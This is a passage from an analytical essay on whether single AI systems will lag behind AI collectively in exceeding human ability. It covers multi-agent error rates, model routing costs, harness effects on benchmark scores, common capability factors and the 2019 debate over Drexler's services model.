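which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On the same budget of 4,800 tokens, a team of ten would have only about 30 tokens per turn, roughly the length of this sentence. They conclude that three or four agents is the practical limit on a fixed budget, although teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven in a separate test.

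*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure, about eight agents, for teams that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at that size, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew. A customer pays for the total, so eight agents are worth using only if they build a better application than a smaller team would, or build it sooner.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

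Suppose a job requires ten handoffs between agents, each handoff succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With twenty handoffs, it is about 36 per cent.

A single agent that takes ten steps, each 95 per cent reliable, faces the same odds. Agents in a team may also misunderstand each other's messages, but one may notice a mistake that another missed. Kim and colleagues found both effects. Single agents omitted something they had already established in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralised teams. Coordination failures, which a single agent can't have, occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

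The same study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computation caused by failed coordination. The amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times when measured by the number of failed tasks.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in seven popular systems for running teams of large language models (LLMs). They sorted the failures into three groups: bad system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. They also noted that teams often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Many of the models they studied, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, but the researchers did not expect better models to solve the problem entirely. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that a badly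 structured organisation can fail even if its members are sophisticated.

Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show how teams of agents can go wrong when estimating probabilities. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's answers until the minority who were right gave in, so more discussion would not have helped.

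One remedy, which *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes, is to give several agents the same step and look for a consensus. If three agents each succeed with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three agents each get a step right 95 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote gets it right about 99.3 per cent of the time. A chain of ten such steps then succeeds 93 per cent of the time instead of 60, but takes three times as much computation. If 2 of the 5 percentage points of error come from mistakes that all three agents make together, voting can't correct those, and the chain succeeds only about 79 per cent of the time. Agents that run on different models might share fewer mistakes, which is a reason to prefer a varied team to a team of copies.

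Checking every step may still not be enough. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed, so someone also has to check how the whole system behaves.

### Sending easy work to cheap models

Teams of different models may remain in use for economic reasons even if one model is best at everything. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the strongest models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect progress to come partly from routers, programs that send each task to a suitable model.

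Suppose a company has 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy. A large model costs $0.20 per task and a small one $0.01. The router sends the easy tasks to the small model and the rest to the large one.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 100 × $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Routing | 80 × $0.01 + 20 × $0.20 | $4.80 |
| Routing, with 8 failures resent to the large model | $4.80 + 8 × $0.20 | $6.40 |

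Routing saves more than two thirds of the money even after the failures, but the company has to find out which eight answers are wrong. If checking each of the small model's 80 answers costs $0.05, the total rises to $10.40. At $0.17 per check, routing costs as much as using the large model for everything.

The saving also depends on the price difference between the models. If the large model's price fell to $0.02 per task, using it for everything would cost $2.00, and routing with eight failures would cost $1.36. A check costing one cent per task would then make routing more expensive than using the large model for everything. Tomašev and colleagues think that specialised models might remain slightly cheaper even if the best models became much less expensive, but a slight difference may not cover the cost of choosing between them.

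Routing in this example divides work and revenue between the two models, but the large model can still do all 100 tasks. The company could switch off the small model and lose only money. The lag depends on what systems can do, so cheap models could lengthen it only if they had abilities that the large model lacked. For example, a hospital might train a small model on records that it can't share. If that model could recognise a rare disease and the large one couldn't, the two together would cover more tasks than the large model alone.

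Prices could still influence abilities indirectly. If most customers bought specialised models, developers would have less revenue to train a single system for everything. But the hardest tasks still go to the large model, and customers may be willing to pay the most for those.

### A theoretical case for routing

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that specialists are better as well as cheaper. It argues mathematically that a system routing tasks to specialists can learn far more efficiently than one large model.

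Liao and colleagues start their argument with the compromises that a shared model has to make. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number θ, and its error is θ² on one task and (θ − 2)² on another. A specialist model with θ = 0 has no error on the first task, and one with θ = 2 has no error on the second. If a single model has to do both tasks and they are weighted equally, the best value is θ = 1, which produces an error of 1 on each. They call this the "Average Trap" and prove a more general version for tasks whose best parameters differ.

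Real models can avoid this problem because their input can indicate which task to do. A model with two adjustable numbers could use one for each task and make no errors on either. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their prompts specify whether to translate or write code. Tasks can still conflict during training, but the proof doesn't show that these conflicts remain important as models grow. The paper's next argument even assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data exactly, and such a model would not have to compromise between tasks on that data.

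The next argument concerns how much data a system needs. Let N be the number of training examples and K the number of kinds of task. Let D be the number of dimensions that describe all possible inputs, and let d be the number needed for the most complicated single kind of task, which is much smaller. Ignoring constant factors, the paper estimates the errors as

single model: N^(−1/D)

routed specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

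For example, let D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10. With a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.50 and the specialists' is about 0.63. With 100 million, the errors are about 0.40 and 0.25. The specialists overtake the single model at around 5 million examples, and their lead then grows.

This result depends on doubtful assumptions. The formula for specialists leaves out the router's mistakes. If the router sent one task in ten to a specialist that failed completely, the overall error could never fall below 0.1, however much data the specialists had. The paper also divides the tasks and training examples cleanly among the specialists, so nothing learned from one kind of task helps with another. General-purpose models owe much of their success to this kind of transfer.

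The calculation depends most on the assumption that the single model starts with no information about how tasks divide and must learn about the whole D-dimensional space of inputs, while the specialists are given the correct division. A neural network can learn some of this structure during training, as Google's translation model did when it learned both its experts and the rule for choosing between them. The calculation therefore supports building or learning some division of labour, but it doesn't favour a team of separate agents over one model with specialised parts.

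Liao and colleagues make a stronger argument when they observe that no single model leads on every benchmark. This is evidence that the best abilities are still spread across systems, though a model could exceed humans without leading on any benchmark.

### Which tasks belong together

Hanson asked in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) whether tasks come in large lumps, meaning broad sets of tasks that one service can do much more efficiently than several. He thought Drexler's critics expected big lumps, much as Marx expected a few giant firms to take over each industry. Most economists no longer expect that, because firms have good reasons to buy many things from others rather than make everything themselves.

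Economists have studied when firms make something and when they buy it. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought people who worried about AI were too quick to ignore this history. He also doubted that the success of neural networks with little visible structure meant that much broader systems would have little structure too.

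The experiments on teams fit this account well. A financial analysis has parts that an orchestrator can describe in a few sentences and combine at the end, so it resembles work that a firm can buy. Each step in crafting a wall depends on the one before, so the task is better left to a single agent. Ngo's example of writing an essay about a complicated idea is probably a much larger task of the same kind.

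The comparison with firms is limited because companies that trade with each other have different staff, while agents that trade may share the same weights. Hanson's evidence about firms is therefore a better guide to how AI systems will organise their work than to how many different models they will need.

Communication protocols make handing over work easier, but they don't remove the need for close coordination. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually share their internal representations directly instead of converting them to text. Ngo also thought that the members of a collective AGI could exchange data at any speed. Faster and richer communication would let teams take on more sequential work, but a team whose members shared all their internal representations would be hard to distinguish from a single system.

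## How far today's single systems match humans across tasks

A team of models can look like one system, so anyone checking whether a single AI has exceeded humans has to decide what counts as a single system. That decision can change a score by tens of points.

### What to count as one system

The narrowest candidate for a single system is a set of weights, which is a file of numbers that does nothing until software runs it. A running instance, meaning one copy of the model working through one conversation, can perform tasks but struggles with long jobs because it loses whatever no longer fits in its context window. A model in its harness can keep notes, use tools and work for days. A product may add other models, including specialised ones.

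The fairest test of whether a single system exceeds humans is probably one that uses the same weights and the same harness for every task. The model should be allowed notes and a computer, since people use them at work. If a developer adjusts the harness for each test, the results come from several systems that share the same weights. If the harness passes the hard part of a task to a separately trained specialist, the result is better evidence about AI collectively than about the model.

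Published scores often fall short of this standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives each model's best score at any effort setting (roughly, how much the model reasons before it answers), so scores in different rows may come from different settings. OpenAI also gave Astra a special instruction for one coding benchmark. On ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time without the released product's safeguards. Most customers can't use the system that earned this score, because the released version refuses to write such attacks.

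Differences in tools also complicate comparisons. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes software that lets a model type commands as well as click and drag in a test of office computer work. The test's main official baselines typically use only the graphical interface. A person at the same computer could also open a command line, so giving the model one makes its comparison with people fairer but its comparison with the other models less fair.

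### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to learn what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games, and gives Astra's results in two harnesses.

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same simple interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

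| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

All twelve scores come from the same model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. This suggests that keeping track of earlier work limited Astra more than reasoning did. At maximum effort, the run also cost less with the adapter ($17,332) than with the Standard harness ($26,098).

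ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking three moves ago without writing it down. The adapter gives Astra a similar memory and adds no knowledge of the games, so it is reasonable to count Astra and the adapter as one system.

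Comparing scores from different harnesses is not a reasonable way to measure progress between models. The Next Web found that people had widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. Sol had also gained from a better harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining its reasoning and compressing its conversations let Sol finish all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

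ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Excluding players who failed a level makes the baseline more demanding, but it still represents a typical successful player, not the best one. The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as an ordinary person.

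A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra run its own code. Astra wrote tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrols would move. Like o3's checking programs, these tools are evidence of the model's own ability, but ARC Prize's human players could not run code.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though Astra's score is nearly perfect. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work outside a game lacks.

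### The best single model and the best of all models

OpenAI's announcement includes a table of scores that lets us estimate how much breadth a user loses by relying on one model. Fourteen of its capability benchmarks have percentage scores for Astra and three Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. The last column gives the highest of the four scores.

| Benchmark | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Best |
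|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 26.9 | 41.4 |
| BenchCAD (professional work) | 95.9 | 84.3 | 67.5 | 82.1 | 95.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.1 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 |
| FrontierCode Extended (coding) | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| FrontierCode Main (coding) | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
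| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 30.0 | 64.6 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96.0 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 56.4 | 63.4 |
| ExploitGym (cybersecurity) | 42.4 | 30.4 | 28.4 | 22.0 | 42.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 95.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 95.0 |
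| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| Average | 71.6 | 66.3 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 72.2 |

Let x(s, b) be the score of model s on benchmark b. The two averages to compare are

best single model: max over s of [mean over b of x(s, b)] = 71.6

best of all models: mean over b of [max over s of x(s, b)] = 72.2

A user who always picked the best model for each task would therefore score only 0.6 points higher on average than one who used Astra for everything. The difference is also small without Astra. The best single model is then Fable 5.1 at 66.3, and picking the best of the three Claude models each time would give 67.4, or 1.1 points more. The Claude models come from one developer, though, so their abilities may be more similar than those of models from different companies.

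Neither average shows whether AI has crossed a threshold, because the table has no human scores and an average can hide a system's worst result. Nearly all of the 0.6 points comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Astra is 7.8 points behind Fable 5.1. If the relevant humans scored 60 on it, AI collectively would have exceeded them on this test, but Astra alone would not have. If they scored 50, both systems would have exceeded them, and if they scored 70, neither would have, so the 7.8-point gap wouldn't affect whether either threshold was crossed on this test.

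The best-of-all average also understates what the models could do together, because it uses one model per benchmark, while a user could pick one per question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions that Astra or Fable 5.1 answers correctly could be anywhere from 65 per cent, if Fable 5.1 gets everything right that Astra does, to 100 per cent, if they never fail on the same question. Their total scores don't show where in this range the share falls.

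Which single model is best also depends on the tests chosen. Astra has the highest average on the fourteen benchmarks, but it scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). The index combines several tests and is also included in OpenAI's announcement.

More seriously, the table includes only general-purpose models. It leaves out systems such as chess engines and protein predictors, which can't take Humanity's Last Exam or repair software, so the 0.6-point gap is only between Astra and a few similar models. The gap between Astra and all existing AI systems together must be larger, because some specialised systems do things that Astra can't do without them.

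### Whether abilities rise together

The small difference between the averages would be unsurprising if models that are good at one task are usually good at others. Psychologists have found this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, general intelligence, to explain it.

If fifty models take twelve tests, and the ones that do well on any test tend to do well on the rest, a single number for each model would predict most of its scores. Principal component analysis finds such a number by taking the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. In human test scores, this component usually captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

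The first principal component has often captured more of the variation in language models' test scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 pretrained models that developers had not yet adapted to follow instructions. The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and the first three captured about 97 per cent. The second component mainly reflected reasoning and the third programming.

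The research organisation Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect from the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings) on twelve benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell to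 59.6 per cent, which is still more than half. The size of the fall is very uncertain, since its 95 per cent interval includes zero.

Zhu then tested whether scores on other benchmarks could predict a model's score on tests that stand in for paid work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The additional factors helped with the best-fitting statistical methods, but not with the alternatives Zhu tried. A customer can therefore get most of the information these benchmarks provide about a model from one number, though probably not all of it.

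The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks the first component's share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study that found a single general factor with another that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

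### Why the common factor exists

The lag depends partly on why models' abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all in one model. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

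If the world is deep, a single system should be able to do most tasks soon after any comparable system can. If it is contingent, a single system will have gaps wherever nobody has paid for the work, most likely in tasks with few customers. A small specialised system might still do those tasks well.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured only about half of the variation in its data. Models scored high on a weaker second component if they were good at using computers and other tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but the resulting skill had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

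By September 2026 that weakness had shrunk. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0. Anthropic may have invested more in mathematics, as the contingent explanation would suggest, or improvements elsewhere may have carried over. Either way, a gap between developers' models that had looked lasting was short-lived.

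### How models can share a weakness

A strong common factor does not mean that models are close to humans at everything. Correlations measure how models differ from one another and ignore the average score on each test. In symbols, a one-factor model of the scores is

x(s, b) = μ(b) + λ(b)g(s) + e(s, b)

where μ(b) is the average score on benchmark b, g(s) is the general ability of model s, λ(b) is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e(s, b) is whatever remains. Subtracting 50 points from every model's score on one benchmark would lower μ(b) and leave all the correlations unchanged. But it could turn a test on which AI beats humans into one on which it loses badly.

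Here is an invented example with two tests.

| | Knowledge test | Spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Humans | 50 | 95 |

The models' scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variation. All three models also do very badly on the spatial test. Spatial scores rise by two points for every three points on the knowledge test, so a model with a perfect knowledge score would still get only about 37 on the spatial test. Model C is the best at both, so a user would gain nothing by combining the models. Its low spatial score therefore keeps Model C below the single-system threshold and AI as a whole below the collective threshold here.

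Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found something similar in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They analysed 156 models and confirmed a general factor across ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models versions of tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one.

Eleven people, relying on memory, scored about 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. The models could see a record of every earlier move, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version. GPT-5's score in one condition rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information. People's main difficulty was remembering the moves, while the models had trouble using moves they could see.

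These models are older than Astra, and the best of them did well. Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score on the easy picture version and 0.79 on the hard one, where its scores varied a lot between runs. On text versions, the leading models matched or exceeded people. So the experiment is stronger evidence that general ability and odd weaknesses can coexist than that current models still have these weaknesses.

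A profile of separate abilities would reveal a system's weaknesses better than a single score. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed a standard of this kind in 2025. As Krakauer describes it, an AGI would match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and the definition builds on a psychological theory that divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge and reasoning with new material. This standard is lower than outperforming the best person at every task, but a model with excellent knowledge and poor memory could still fail it.

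### Computer work that takes hours

Many of the benchmarks in OpenAI's table consist of well-defined problems, but office work often requires collecting information from several places over a long period while the situation changes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators designed for this kind of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

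In one task, an agent has to submit an expense claim. It follows a tutorial for an old reimbursement website, finds the right amount on messy receipts, traces the order through an email account and a bank account, and recovers the employee's details from an earlier report. The documents contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask them. Meanwhile, a new email changes what the agent should do.

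Software checks the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent passes. According to Epoch AI, binary accuracy counts only the tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. The difference matters because a reimbursement claim with the right amount but the wrong employee number may get most of the partial credit and still not be paid.

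In June 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a partial score of 54.8 per cent and full completion of 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Its average on the tasks it didn't finish must therefore have been

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 43 per cent

A tracker of agent benchmarks kept by Steel.dev lists higher scores since then. The last column below repeats the calculation for each system.

| System | Partial score | Fully completed | Average on unfinished tasks |
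|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | |

These results don't support a precise ranking. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and Simular, which makes Sai, helped create the benchmark. But the improvement over a few months is probably real. On its offline subset, OpenAI reported scores of 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6 per cent for Astra, while the simulated time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40.

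Agents in the original study forgot constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and finished without checking their work. They rarely failed at clicking or writing code. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their mistakes. On the longest tasks, the full completion rate fell almost to zero even where partial scores remained high.

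Two people independently completed each task while the developers were checking the benchmark, so humans can do the tasks. But this doesn't establish how often a skilled worker would satisfy all 27 checkpoints on the first attempt. A fair comparison needs that rate, because people also make mistakes in expense claims.

### Reliability over long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon, at which it succeeds four times out of five, is always shorter.

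A simple model shows how much shorter it could be. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its horizon for a success rate q is

T(q) = T(0.5) × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about nine minutes. Real agents may not fail at a constant rate, because they may repair some of their mistakes and some tasks may be too hard for them from the start. Still, an agent with a reported horizon of ten hours may be too unreliable to work unsupervised for an afternoon.

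For the same reason, an agent with a ten-hour horizon may still be worse than people at ten-hour tasks. If skilled people complete such a task 90 per cent of the time and the agent completes it half the time, the agent is well below human level, although it may be much cheaper and able to try again.

Some tests now last much longer than ten hours. In June 2026, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, in which a model can spend weeks rebuilding an existing program from scratch without help. Some programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. The best model had scored 56 per cent by early July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Programming is one of models' strongest subjects, and on MirrorCode they could check their work by running it, so they wouldn't necessarily score as well on weeks-long tasks that are harder to check.

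### Paid work and learning on the job

GDPval tests models on economically valuable tasks, and the leaderboard that Zhu analysed reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 200 points above another should win about 76 per cent of comparisons with it, since 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76. The ratings show how models compare with people only if the comparisons also include people's work.

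Zhu found that GDPval and the other economic benchmarks correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. A company can therefore learn a lot from academic scores when choosing between models, but not when deciding whether to replace an employee, because the correlations could be the same whether all the models were above or below the employee's level.

Astra has plenty of room for improvement on OpenAI's own tests of professional work, scoring 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, 40.9 per cent on internal data science tasks and 50.0 per cent on internal design tasks. These scores lack a human comparison, so they don't show how Astra compares with experts. A score of 41 per cent would be better than expert performance on a hard test where experts score 30 per cent, but far worse on an easy test where they score 95 per cent.

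Learning on the job may be the hardest of these abilities to test. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn the rules of a new game and use them a few minutes later. But an accountant in a new job learns over months which suppliers send wrong invoices, which manager wants a phone call and why last year's shortcut failed. A product with fixed weights can keep that knowledge only in notes or records.

OpenAI has started to build this into its coding product, Codex. Earlier models summarised their work when the context window filled up, and could lose details such as why a repair had failed. Astra can keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones. Good searchable notes could replace much of what an employee remembers, but they would not by themselves give the model the judgment that a person develops from practice. Testing whether a system develops such judgment would require following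 it through months of work and checking whether it improved.

### Which gaps bear on the lag

If every AI system does worse than humans at a task, AI stays below both thresholds. A task can add to the lag only if some AI system beats humans at it and the broadest general system doesn't.

Long computer tasks probably keep AI below both thresholds. Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7 per cent of its tasks and Sai 28.25 per cent of its own. Even if they had faced the same tasks and completed entirely different ones, together they would have completed only about 70 per cent. The failures that *OSWorld 2.0* describes, such as forgetting constraints, occurred in models from several developers, so combining those models would probably not correct every failure.

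Large differences between AI systems are not always evidence about the lag. On a test of reading printed string quartets into digital notation, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19. Astra also did better than Sol on nearly everything else, so the system with this ability was already broad. The gap would have been a reason to expect a lag if a specialized music-reading program had scored 0.84 and no general model had scored above 0.19.

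For general-purpose models, Humanity's Last Exam is the test most likely to add to the lag, but whether it does depends on how the human score is defined. A question about ancient Syriac might be easy for one scholar and impossible for nearly everyone else. Both models are far ahead of any one person answering the whole exam, but they probably still fall short of the best expert on many of the questions.

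The gap between general models and AI as a whole is clearer in fields such as protein structure, where a specialised system exceeds people and a general model has to call it to do the same. General-purpose models have similar strengths and many of the same weaknesses, so the evidence of 2026 gives little reason to expect a long lag between those models collectively exceeding humans and one of them doing so. The evidence does not show how many tasks are like protein prediction, or how many of those a general model will learn to do, or build a tool for, on its own.

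## How long single systems would lag behind the collective

AI systems could collectively exceed humans while still relying on specialized systems for some tasks, such as predicting protein structures. Building a unified AGI would then take further research, and people discussing Drexler's report in 2019 disagreed about how much. Since then, AI has begun to speed up such research.

### What Ngo, Drexler and Wei Dai expected

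In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo was sympathetic to the claim that services would take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman AGI existed. He suggested this could happen if deep learning mastered jobs one at a time without learning to reason generally. That looks less likely now that broad training has turned out to help with many jobs at once.

Ngo's claim could also be true without any lag between the two thresholds, since "most cognitively difficult jobs" is a lower bar than every cognitive task. For example, services might take over 80 per cent of these jobs in 2035, while the other 20 per cent remain beyond AI until 2045, when the first system that can do them can also do everything else. Society would have changed enormously ten years before unified AGI, but AI would have crossed both thresholds in 2045.

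Drexler thought that AGI agents, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. Those breakthroughs would cause a long lag only if they were hard even for superhuman research services, and he gives no reason to think they would be. His case for a long lag therefore depends more on a lack of demand for AGI agents, or on somebody preventing their development, than on the difficulty of building them. It also concerns only AGI agents, so a unified AGI of another kind could arrive without those breakthroughs.

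Wei Dai doubted there would be a significant lag, since people could almost immediately combine existing services into an AGI or use them to design one. When Shah listed the sections of Drexler's report that seemed to answer him, Dai replied that in most of them Drexler argued only that AGI wouldn't come before the services, so it could still come a week later.

Dai also thought many people would have a strong motive to hurry if an early AGI might let them take over the world. Shah suspected Drexler would answer that an AGI wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had, so it wouldn't give its builder that power. That may be right, but someone who wrongly believed an AGI would give them that power would still build one.

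Dai's view holds only if the services can work together without much further research and somebody has access to all the ones that matter. Peter McCluskey questioned the second condition. He read Drexler as expecting senior decision-makers to have planning services that they would probably keep from the public. Other people might have a self-driving car, a translator, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover, which don't obviously amount to an AGI. But this assumes that fairly responsible organisations would be well ahead of everyone else, which McCluskey thought was one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. Restricting access also wouldn't stop an organisation that had all the services from combining them.

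### Whether long-range planning comes last

Shah offered a reason for a delay that Dai hadn't found in the report. The AI techniques of 2019 produced systems that optimised over a limited period, such as one game or one conversation. It was unclear how to make a single system that planned over many years, but combining bounded services seemed much easier. One service could spend an hour writing a plan, and another could carry out the next step of whatever plan it received. Each would optimise only over a limited period, but together they could complete a long project.

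Dai answered that in 2019 it was unclear how to do many of the things a full set of services would have to do, and asked why long-range planning should be the last of them. Shah shared what he took to be Drexler's intuition that long-range planning was more fundamentally hard, but he didn't really know why. One possible reason was that machine learning seemed good at learning tasks and bad at explicit reasoning. Services could partly make up for this by using simulators, pooling data from many copies, or trying many designs and keeping the best. Shah could also imagine an exception, in which reinforcement learning in a very complex environment produced a long-range planner because nothing else did well there. He agreed with Dai that this was an important crux, and that the arguments weren't strong enough for everybody to accept Drexler's position.

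Even if Shah was right about the difficulty, it may not create a lag. A task such as planning a ten-year research programme adds to the lag only if a team of services masters it before any single system does. Shah's planner and executor might be such a team, but a developer could run both on the same weights in the same harness, and the result could reasonably be called a single system. His argument is a better reason to expect a delay before AGI agents, which pursue long-term goals of their own, than before a unified AGI.

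Single models have also become much better at long tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Sixteen hours is much shorter than ten years, and the test tasks had clearer goals than most plans do. But a single general-purpose model reached that horizon, which is some evidence against the idea that long tasks will remain a speciality of teams.

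### A toy model of the lag

The following toy model shows how faster research could shorten the lag. Its numbers are invented. Let U be the research still needed to build a unified AGI when AI crosses the collective threshold, measured in years of work at the pace of human researchers. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds up research, and f the fraction of the work that AI can't speed up. If the work has to be done in sequence, the lag in years is

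L = U × (f + (1 − f)/s)

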